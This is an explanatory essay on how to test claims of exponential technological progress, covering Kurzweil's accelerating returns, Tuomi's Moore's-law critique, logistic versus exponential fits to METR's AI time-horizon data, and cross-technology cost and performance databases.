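# Testing exponential trend claims against the record of other technologies

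## What a claim of exponential progress asserts

An exponential trend is change by a constant percentage per unit of time. Engineers and economists have recorded exponential or nearly exponential trends in the number of transistors on a chip, the price of computing and the cost of sequencing DNA. Forecasters often conclude that a technology, today usually artificial intelligence (AI), is exceptional because some measure of it forms a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. That conclusion depends on how other technologies look on the same kind of chart, and many of them also improve exponentially.

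### The formula and the logarithmic axis

A quantity that starts at y0 and changes exponentially has, after t years, the value

y = y0·e^(rt)

where e is about 2.718 and r is the annual log rate, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the quantity changes in a year. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln y = ln y0 + rt, the equation of a straight line with slope r. A logarithmic axis does this work for the eye. It gives equal distances to equal ratios, so that the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r, since 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For a falling price r is negative, and dividing 0.693 by its size gives the halving time.

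In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) gave figures for the growth of the internet. Over two years in the 1980s, the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years. Both are fourfold rises, so the growth rate r is ln 4 divided by 2, or 0.693 per year, and the doubling time is one year. On a logarithmic axis, the two rises have the same slope and length. On a linear axis tall enough to show the second, the first is invisible because 60,000 new nodes are a thousandth of 60 million.

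A given annual percentage describes a faster exponential change when it is a fall than when it is a rise. A rise of 30% a year has a log rate of 0.262 and doubles a quantity in 32 months, while a fall of 30% a year has a log rate of −0.357 and halves it in 23 months. The two are easy to mix up, and this mistake affects one of the best-known critiques of exponential claims.

### Five claims from one chart

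People use a single straight line on a logarithmic chart to support at least five claims, and each calls for its own comparison.

- The shape is exponential, meaning that r stayed the same over the period plotted. The test is to compare the straight line with other curves through the same points. One rival is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. No second technology comes into it.
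- The rate is high. "High" means something only beside the log rates of other technologies, worked out for a similar measure.
- The trend will last. The evidence for this is how long earlier trends of the same kind ran, and it has to include the ones that stopped.
- The trend is speeding up, so that r itself rises. An analyst has to compare the early and late parts of the one series, and then check how often equally large changes of pace turn up in other series and come to nothing.
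- The effects will be large. Here the comparison is with what earlier technologies did to output, work or daily life when they improved by a similar factor. How well the line fits has no bearing on it.

A technology can grow quickly with little visible effect. In the internet figures, the network grew just as fast in the 1980s as in the 1990s, but by Kurzweil's own account the general public did not notice the earlier growth.

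A control comparison applies the same measurement and curve fit to other technologies, called the reference class, to see whether a result is unusual. The answer can depend on which technologies are included. For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares the price of AI with the prices of DNA sequencing, computing, lithium batteries and electricity. The word "any" in the title covers far more than these four, although the text claims only that the pace seems to be unmatched. The claim is therefore about as strong as the case for treating these four technologies as representative of the rest. Even if it is right, it is a claim about rate and doesn't establish how long the price will keep falling.

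### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's essay made all five claims at once. The law in its title describes evolution, and Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In his account, each stage produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises. A single approach to a problem, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. A new paradigm then takes over, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential.

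The main exhibit is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, with speed per $1,000 on a logarithmic axis. It covers five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curve upward instead of forming a straight line. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time of the essay. These correspond to log rates of 0.23, 0.35 and 0.69 per year. Kurzweil called this pattern "double" exponential growth, in which r itself grows exponentially.

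Kurzweil offers a simple model to explain the curve. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the power of a computer at constant cost, with V proportional to W. If knowledge accumulates in proportion to V, W grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially, and lets knowledge accumulate in proportion to N times V. The relative growth rate of W is then proportional to N, so the rate itself grows exponentially. The solution printed in the essay is different, because its exponent grows with the square of time and its relative growth rate therefore rises only linearly. The curve Kurzweil fits to the 49 machines is a true double exponential. Its relative growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, as the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over fourteen months in 2000.

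The essay's figure of about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the 2001 rate, comes from the statement that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, not from this curve. If the first decade runs at twice the 2001 rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, the ten decades add up to 20,460 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in jumps, the total is about 14,800 years.

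Either sum needs a unit of progress, and the essay has none that covers all of technology. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), had to assume that "progress" had something to do with human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and concluded on that basis that Kurzweil must be wildly wrong. Someone who takes "progress" to mean computing speed per dollar would get a different answer.

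Kurzweil's forecasts about daily life are hard to score for a similar reason. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie discusses a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming small enough to embed in clothing. This was false if taken literally, but if it meant only that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work, it was already true in 2005, when such devices were on sale. Rennie complains that most of the forecasts have so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable. Such forecasts cannot count for or against a claim about effects.

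### Picked examples and the dispute with Tuomi

Critics also objected to the choice of data points. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether the trends are predictive models or lines drawn through arbitrarily chosen milestones. The chart of 49 machines is open to this objection because Kurzweil describes the machines as "famous", and a machine may be famous because it was unusually fast for its price. Selecting such machines would not by itself create a rise of many orders of magnitude, but it could easily bend the line, and Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration is that bend.

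Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the measure chosen. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber report that processor clock speed stopped improving exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip went on rising as before. An author writing about computing after 2004 could therefore show that exponential growth had continued, using transistor counts, or that it had ended, using clock speed. Muehlhauser and Rieber add that Kurzweil knew about the break in clock speed and tends to stress performance per dollar, which they think is reasonable because buyers care about what their money gets them.

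*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) made the most detailed attack, on the best-known claim of exponential progress. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on the chips that were cheapest per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the claim to a doubling every two years on the most complex chips. Other people later supplied the well-known figure of 18 months and extended the law to processing power and the price of computing. Tuomi checked each version against data.

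Intel's microprocessors had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000. Over the whole period, that is a log rate of 0.34 and a doubling time of about 24.5 months, close to Moore's second version. The pace was uneven, however. Tuomi found a doubling time of roughly 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months for the processors after the 80386 of the 1980s, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. A late jump then raised the average pace again, which Tuomi attributes largely to a change in what was on the chip. One Celeron processor of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million because Intel had moved fast memory onto the same piece of silicon.

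Tuomi also points out that chart-makers can date the same chip in different ways. The 16-kilobit memory chip could be plotted at 1976, when customers could first buy it, or perhaps at 1983, when shipments peaked. That much choice over dates makes it easy to get a straight line.

Tuomi's case on prices is weaker than it looks because he miscalculates the halving times. He relies on estimates that quality-adjusted desktop computer prices fell by about 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. He converts these into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, all longer than the 18 months in the popular version of the law. But those are the doubling times for *rises* of 18%, 34% and 41%. The correct halving times are 42, 20 and 16 months, so in the late 1990s prices fell faster than the popular version requires. His other two objections still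 hold. The rate was far from constant, and a rival estimate of the yearly fall from 1995 to 2000 was only 17%.

Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers could never have existed: a machine he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second (0.25 MIPS), and a 1,000-MIPS machine recently bought for $2,000. Kurzweil thought Tuomi was trying to prove that progress in computing was linear, but Muehlhauser and Rieber observe that Tuomi had not said this. They attribute the disagreement to the word "exponential", which Tuomi used in the strict sense and Kurzweil used very loosely.

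Kurzweil's two machines illustrate the difference. If "several million" means three million and "recently" means 2003, performance per dollar rose about six-million-fold in 36 years, an average doubling time of 19 months. Tuomi could accept that figure without changing his position. An exponential curve passes through any two positive points, so two machines give an average rate but cannot show whether the rate was constant. Kurzweil and Tuomi disagreed less on the strict question than their tone suggests, because the rate is not constant across Kurzweil's own 49 machines either. Kurzweil saw r rising in the price of computing, while Tuomi saw it falling for much of the history of Intel's transistor counts. Burg and Ausubel later returned to the strict question in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, examining whether a simple exponential describes processors at all.

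### Two AI series

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model attempt the same tasks. Models generally succeed on tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. The logistic curve describes one model across many task lengths, so it does not imply that progress will level off. METR shows the trend across models in a separate chart, which plots their time horizons on a logarithmic axis against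 their release dates.

Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study by Pplware, the benchmarks are a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, the harder FrontierMath problems, the science exam GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and a set of "mystery game" puzzles. For each score and date, Epoch finds the cheapest model that reaches that score. The cost covers all the tokens a model uses, the small chunks of text by which companies charge, so a model with cheap tokens but long answers gains no advantage. Epoch also adjusts scores so that guessing earns zero. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, so a score of 75% there means 81.25% correct answers.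 OpenAI's o3 reached that score in January 2025 at an average of 30 cents per question, by Roodman and Bye's estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also examines how the price of running language models has changed at a given level of performance.

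## What a good exponential fit can show

On METR's chart, time horizons form a nearly straight line against release dates. METR's paper introducing the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports an R² of at least 0.96 for an exponential curve through 12 models. R² is the share of the variation in a series that a fitted line accounts for, and it equals 1 when every point lies on the line. It bears only on whether the shape is exponential, and it is weak evidence even for that, because curves of quite different shapes score as high.

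### A regression on seven models

The calculation is short enough to repeat. Kwa and colleagues give horizons for seven models that each set a record, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the release dates. The table leaves out Claude 3 Opus because its 6.4-minute horizon was below the record at the time.

| Model | Release date | Measured horizon | Horizon on the fitted line | Measured ÷ fitted |
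|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 1.14 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | Nov 2023 | 8.6 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 18.2 minutes | 20.2 minutes | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 29.0 minutes | 30.6 minutes | 0.95 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 39.2 minutes | 35.5 minutes | 1.10 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 110 minutes | 55.3 minutes | 1.99 |

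The first step is to take the natural logarithm of each horizon h. The second is to find the line ln h = a + rt that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible, a residual being the vertical distance from a point to the line. The slope that does this is

r = Σ(t − mean t)(ln h − mean ln h) / Σ(t − mean t)²

For these seven models the two sums are 33.2 and 27.2, so r is 1.22 per year and the doubling time is 207 days. METR's estimate from its larger set of models is also 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

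The squared residuals add up to 0.97, and the squared distances of the points from their average add up to 41.6, so R² is 1 − 0.97/41.6, or 0.98. Yet o3's horizon is twice the fitted value and GPT-4o's is half. Errors of that size hardly lower R² because the horizons span a factor of 3,300, which makes the 41.6 so large. GPT-2, from 2019, contributes 31.7 of it. Without GPT-2, R² drops to 0.89 and the doubling time shortens to 140 days.

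The residuals also show the pattern that appears when a straight line is fitted to points that bend upward. The first point is above the line, the next four are below it and the last two are above it. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days but the fit became slightly less linear.

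### Why so many series score well

Any series that rises steadily will have a high R² when fitted with an exponential. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and gains one unit a year for ten years grows linearly, and its yearly percentage gain falls from 10% to about 5%. An exponential fitted to those 11 points still has an R² of 0.99. The R² is also 0.99 for 11 evenly spaced points on a perfect logistic curve, running from 1% to 50% of its ceiling, even though the growth rate has halved by the end.

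A better use of R² is to compare curves on the same data. Kwa and colleagues tried a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which goes to infinity at a finite date, and both fitted poorly. They did not fit logistic or double exponential curves because they judged 12 points too few to support the extra parameters. That is a sensible reason to prefer the simpler curve, but it leaves the more flexible ones untested.

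Exponential fits to short series are unstable. In exploratory work on models released in 2023 and 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months. When they used only the 2024 models, they found about three months.

The errors in a time series are also rarely independent. A year above the trend tends to follow another year above it, so 20 yearly observations contain less information than 20 separate experiments. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation ρ of 0.8, 20 observations are worth about two independent ones, by the usual approximation for an average, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Standard errors that ignore this correlation are far too small.

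Another reason METR's errors are correlated is that all the models attempt the same tasks. If METR happens to pick tasks that are hard for their length, every horizon comes out low. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon, which is reasonable if the error shifts the whole line up or down by the same amount. An error that differs between short and long tasks would bend the line. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found, for example, that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Allowing for this substantially changes the horizons of several models in that range. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

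Charts of the frontier have their own upward bias because they include only models that set records, and a series of records cannot fall. It would rise even if each new model were a random draw from an unchanging population, but it would rise slowly. Ge and colleagues count 28 models in METR's data, 15 of which METR labels as state of the art. Twenty-eight random draws would produce about four records on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/28). Selecting only record-setters therefore can't explain a rise as steep and regular as METR's.

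Residuals are often more informative than R². The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* inspects four charts on which Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, drew exponential curves through benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions, the curve lies above all of the latest eight models. On Humanity's Last Exam, another such set, it lies above the earliest and latest of nine models and below those in the middle. The curve for GDPval, a test of professional work, fits closely, but it is based on only five points and would have passed the maximum score of 100% within seven weeks. The post concludes that the curves are really logistic. Percentage scores must eventually level off because no model can score above 100%, so a bend caused by this limit doesn't show whether the models' abilities are levelling off.

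### How an S-curve passes for an exponential

The logistic curve has the formula

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

where M is the ceiling, t0 the date at which the curve reaches half the ceiling, and a the growth rate at the start. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 gives the matching exponential, E = M·e^(a(t − t0)). Dividing one by the other gives

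X/E = 1 / (1 + e^(a(t − t0))) = 1 − f

where f is X/M, the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached. At a fraction f of its ceiling, then, a logistic curve lies below the matching exponential by that same fraction f. At 10% of the ceiling the gap is 10%, and at the halfway point it is 50%. The growth rate falls in step, from a to a(1 − f).

A gap of 10% is smaller than the yearly scatter of many series, and far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's time horizons. METR (2026) puts the error bars at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. A logistic curve falls to half the value of its matching exponential only when it is halfway to its ceiling. Combining data from several models could reveal a smaller gap, but correlated errors limit how much this helps.

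In practice, the gap between a logistic curve and an exponential is even harder to see, because the analyst fits the exponential to the data, and the fit hides part of the slowdown by settling on a lower growth rate. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives the example of cumulative oil production in the United States. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential fits the data about as well as a logistic curve. The two separate only after 1951, when cumulative production had reached about 20% of the ceiling that Modis fitted.

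Much of a slowdown may already have happened by the time it becomes visible. A logistic curve takes 3.2 times its early doubling time to rise from 10% to 50% of its ceiling. With an early doubling time of seven months, the rise takes 22 months.

### Modis and the question of when

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, used the logistic curve to argue against Kurzweil. In his account, the rate of natural growth is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth that remains, so every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve. Modis also estimates how much growth is left after the "knee", Kurzweil's term for the moment when an exponential starts to rise abruptly. An exponential has no such point, so Modis reinterprets the knee as the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. For US oil, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, he places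 it at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, which would leave at most a 14-fold increase.

Modis assumed a ceiling for transistor counts rather than deriving it from the data. He expected three more generations of chips, each at most doubling the count, so he set the ceiling at eight times the existing count, which put that count at 12.5% of the ceiling.

Even when Modis does fit a ceiling, its level can depend heavily on the period chosen. An S-curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion, while one fitted to population since the time of Christ reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. Modis gives an uncertainty of up to ±75% for the larger figure, but the two ceilings differ more than a hundredfold. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR makes the same objection to fitting a logistic curve to its own data, because small differences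 in the early part of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

Modis's forecasts have a mixed record. An S-curve fitted to US deaths from AIDS up to 1988 put the ceiling at 2.3% of all deaths, and the data for the next decade followed the curve closely. A successful forecast is much better evidence than a good fit, although Modis chose this example after the fact. The forecast for the internet went wrong. Modis put the ceiling at 72% of the population in the United States and not much above 67% in the European Union, and expected the rest of the world to reach a ceiling of 33% in ten years. Modis expected a new wave of growth only after a decade of slow growth. By the International Telecommunication Union's count, about two thirds of the world's population was online in 2022.

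In a reply printed with the chapter, Kurzweil agreed that single paradigms follow S-curves and repeated that successive ones keep the overall exponential going. Computing per dollar had not slowed down, and by his reading of the physical limits it could still improve trillions of times. Modis answers that a series of S-curves has an S-shaped envelope, which also levels off. They could both be right, since Kurzweil also accepts an ultimate limit. Knowing that growth must end is not enough to forecast the next five or ten years, because the forecast depends on when it ends.

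### Two S-curves fitted to METR's data

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 state-of-the-art models in METR's data, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the yearly gain in minutes starts to shrink, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau in the near future was at least plausible.

This result depends on how the errors were measured. METR's regression uses the logarithms of the horizons, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model. The logistic fit minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of two adds almost nothing to the sum of squared errors, while the same mistake for GPT-5, with a horizon of 137 minutes, adds about 17 million times as much. The most recent models therefore determine almost all of the curve's shape.

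Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two components, which separates the capability of the basic language model from the "reasoning" that developers have trained into models since o1:

h = γ1·B·(1 + γ2·R)

Here B is base capability, R is reasoning capability (zero for models without it), and γ1 and γ2 are constants. In the main version, B and R each follow a logistic curve over time. Because the components multiply, the total can keep looking exponential if reasoning takes off while base capability levels off. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more and more slowly between the first and the last, and then levels off. Kurzweil's chain of paradigms has much the same structure, but unlike Kurzweil, Ge and colleagues do not assume that another component will arrive.

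The fitted model puts the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its mean squared error is 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential and 27 for the simple logistic curve. Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons, because they fitted and scored the curves on the same few models, their own curves have more parameters, and the fits minimise different kinds of error. The extra parameters matter because a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential. Under the same measure of error, the best logistic curve can therefore hardly fit worse than the best exponential, whatever the true shape of the trend.

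The paper presents its analysis as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation. Its version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which claims more than the fits can support.

Later models contradict the simple logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025. The horizons measured on either side of that date were 110 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, which implies a ceiling of about four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the fit, was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so it could not rule out that ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an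 interval of 5 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling.

The two-component model is harder to check because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Results from AI models released before then cannot distinguish the two, and the series that Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed ends in May 2026, with Claude Mythos. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, uses a similar idea about reasoning but predicts a milder slowdown. It estimates that growth has recently been about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Slower exponential growth without a plateau would fit that forecast.

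### Forecasting points outside the fit

Statisticians can penalise a curve for extra parameters, but the curve that scores best after the penalty does not always forecast best. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) shows this in a small test on five growth series from a toy system that discovers equations. Over the full 500 rounds, a curve that levels off scored best on a standard measure that penalises parameters. When the researchers fitted the curves to the first 100 rounds and forecast the other 400, a plain power law gave the most accurate forecast on all five series.

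The choice of held-out data also matters. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results: an exponential, two that grow faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. Moss scored each curve on how well it predicted each result from the others. The four scores were nearly equal, but the forecasts differed widely. On average, the exponential reached a horizon of one working month in September 2028, and the quadratic, one of the two faster curves, reached it in November 2027. The curve that levels off almost never reached it. A commenter from METR objected that the older models, back to GPT-2, would count against some of the curves. Moss added them, and the scores were still close. This kind of test mostly checks predictions within the period of the data, where all four curves agree. Nguyen and Fithian tested their fit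 on groups of tasks they had left out, which checks the estimates of individual horizons but not the growth curve.

Kwa and colleagues came closer to testing the curve itself. They first measured a trend for models from 2023 onward, using tasks too hard for older models. They then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and compared the results with the recent trend extended backward. The doubling time is 172 days for the recent trend and 207 days for the full series, a difference within the margin of error. That margin was wide, but the comparison supports a roughly constant rate better than the R² does, because the older models could have fallen far from the extended trend.

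The seven-model regression can also be tested against later results, since its data end in April 2025. Extended to February 2026, the line gives a horizon of about two and a half hours, about a fifth of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and well below the interval of 5 to 66 hours. The line fitted without GPT-2 gives about six hours, which is inside the interval, so it forecast better despite its lower R² (0.89 rather than 0.98). This is weak evidence, because it rests on one noisy measurement and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. Still, the long-run exponential and the simple logistic curve both gave forecasts that were too low.

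The result can also depend on what is measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on work inside the company. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolated. An exponential that fits results on benchmark tasks could therefore fail to fit results on everyday work.

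An analyst needs many forecasts that can be checked against outcomes to learn how far to trust a type of curve, and finished series are a convenient source. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) fitted logistic curves to epidemics that had already ended in several regions of China and found that the error depended on how far along the curve the data reached. Hindcasts over many technologies test exponential trends in the same way.

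## How common exponential improvement is, and why

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 62 technologies, using what was then the largest database of its kind. It includes transistors and solar power, but also beer, sodium and aluminium. For each technology, the database gives yearly production and inflation-adjusted unit cost, without gaps, for 10 to 39 years.

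The paper argues against the common view that exponential improvement is unusual. It quotes Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who in 2010 called such improvement "rare" and said that the example of information technology had spoiled and confused people. If he was right, an exponential trend in AI would be remarkable for its shape alone.

### Six laws and a hindcast

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas that earlier writers had proposed for the fall in unit cost.

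| Law | Cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Moore's law | time | y = B·e^(−mt) |
| Wright's law | cumulative production | y = B·x^(−w) |
| Wright's law with a lag | cumulative production a year earlier | y = B·(x − q)^(−w) |
| Goddard's law | production in the current year | y = B·q^(−s) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | current and cumulative production | y = B·q^(−s)·x^(−w) |
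| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | y = B·e^(−mt)·x^(−w) |

Here y is the unit cost, t the time in years, q the year's production and x everything produced so far. The other letters are constants that differ between technologies. The formulas reflect different ideas about what causes progress. In Moore's law, costs fall with time alone. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, costs fall with experience, measured by past production. Goddard's law attributes the whole fall to economies of scale.

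Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They picked a past date, fitted a formula to all the data up to that date, forecast the cost in each later year and compared the forecasts with the real costs. They repeated this for every usable date, technology and formula. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the real cost, and compared the formulas using a statistical model that allows for correlated errors.

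The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. The other five forecast about equally well. Goddard's law was worse at short range, and the Sinclair formula and, to a lesser extent, Moore's law were worse at long range. Wright's law gave the best forecasts overall, but its advantage over Moore's law was only borderline statistically significant. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law.

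Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The typical errors were large, a factor of two for the 2020 forecast and about a factor of five for the 2030 forecast.

Nagy and colleagues reply to Gates that information technology is special in its rate of improvement, not its form, because beer and gas pipelines also follow Moore's law, only more slowly. The evidence for this is good but incomplete, because none of the six formulas levels off at a ceiling, so the hindcast never tested an exponential against a logistic curve. The exponential fits to individual series also ranged from very good to rather poor. Nagy and colleagues also cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over longer periods than their data cover, so the form of its improvement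 may be unusual too, but only over many decades.

### Rates from milk to DNA sequencing

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used much of the same database and added a few series, for a total of 66. Costs fell by a statistically significant amount in 53 of them. The table shows some of the rates, with a minus sign where the cost rose.

| Technology | Years of data | Annual log rate of decline | Yearly change in cost | Halving time |
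|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 0.58 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | −39% | 17 months |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 0.45 | −36% | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | −30% | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 0.12 | −11% | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 0.08 | −8% | 9 years |
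| Beer (Japan) | 18 | 0.03 | −3% | 23 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 0.02 | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | −0.01 | +1% | none |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | −0.13 | +14% | none |

Only the first five rows have rates above 0.12. Four are computer or communications hardware and the fifth is DNA sequencing. The other 48 improving technologies have rates from 0.01 to 0.12. The median of all 53 is 0.07, a rate at which a cost halves in about ten years. Exponential declines in cost are therefore not unusual in this database, though few are fast enough to halve a cost every two years.

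The sample behind these figures may favour successful products, because Farmer and Lafond used whatever series were available. Of the 53 series, 39 are for chemicals, with data from a 1972 book. The products also changed over time. A television from 1950 and one from 1970 each count as one unit, so the falling price understates the improvement.

The other 13 series include motor gasoline, refined cane sugar, US corn, crude oil and nuclear power. A technology that misses the significance threshold may still be improving. The estimated rate for corn is 0.02, the same as for milk, but the price of corn varies so much from year to year that 34 years of data are not enough to distinguish a fall of 2% a year from no trend.

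Coal shows why some costs do not fall. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found that the US price of coal had fluctuated for about 130 years without a long-term trend. Coal is a traded commodity, so if everyone expected its price to fall, traders could profit from that expectation, and their trades would move the price at once. This leaves the price following something close to a random walk. The power stations that burn coal behaved more like a technology. Their average efficiency rose more than tenfold in 80 years, from below 3%, and the cost of building them fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose. Even if the stations become much cheaper, the electricity will still cost at least as much as the coal used to generate it.

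The price of electricity from coal depends partly on technology, which engineers can improve, and partly on the price of coal, which they mostly can't. The smaller the share of raw materials in a product's cost, the longer its cost can keep falling. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956, in 2013 dollars, to $0.82 in 2013, an average log rate of 0.14 per year over 57 years.

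### Performance instead of cost

Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has measured the performance of products, usually per dollar, kilogram or unit of volume. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists improvement rates for each domain, defined as a set of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge, such as combustion engines or fuel cells.

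Hybrid corn, measured in bushels per acre, is the slowest domain, at 1.2% a year. Electric motors improved at 3.1%, incandescent lamps at 4.5%, batteries at 7.0% and aircraft at 12.2%. The fastest domains include computer memory chips at 43.2%, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) at 47.5%, wireless communication at 50.4% and optical communication at 65.1%. These percentages are log rates, so the 65.1% for optical communication is equivalent to a gain of 92% a year.

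The median of the 30 rates is 0.15, about twice the median for unit costs. This doesn't mean that performance improves twice as fast as costs fall, because the two databases contain different technologies and the MIT measures often combine several qualities. The measure for 3D printing is speed times build volume, divided by layer thickness, machine size and cost. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, its rate of 0.376 is the sum of five rates, and five qualities each improving at about 0.075 a year would produce it. The choice of denominator seems to matter less. According to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), the underlying study used 71 measures in 28 domains and got similar rates per dollar and per unit of other constraints such as volume.

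The databases can disagree even about the same technology. Solar modules have a rate of 0.10 in both, but DNA sequencing improved at 0.29 in the MIT data and at 0.84 in Farmer and Lafond's. The MIT rate is based on seven data points from 1970 to 2004, and Farmer and Lafond's is based on 13 years of annual costs. A comparison of AI with DNA sequencing would therefore use a benchmark about three times higher with Farmer and Lafond's data than with MIT's.

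The exponential fits in the MIT data have an R² of at least 0.90 in 21 of the 30 domains, and the lowest is 0.73. The fit for fuel cells has an R² of 0.99, but it uses only five data points. Like charts of the AI frontier, the fits also include only products that set records.

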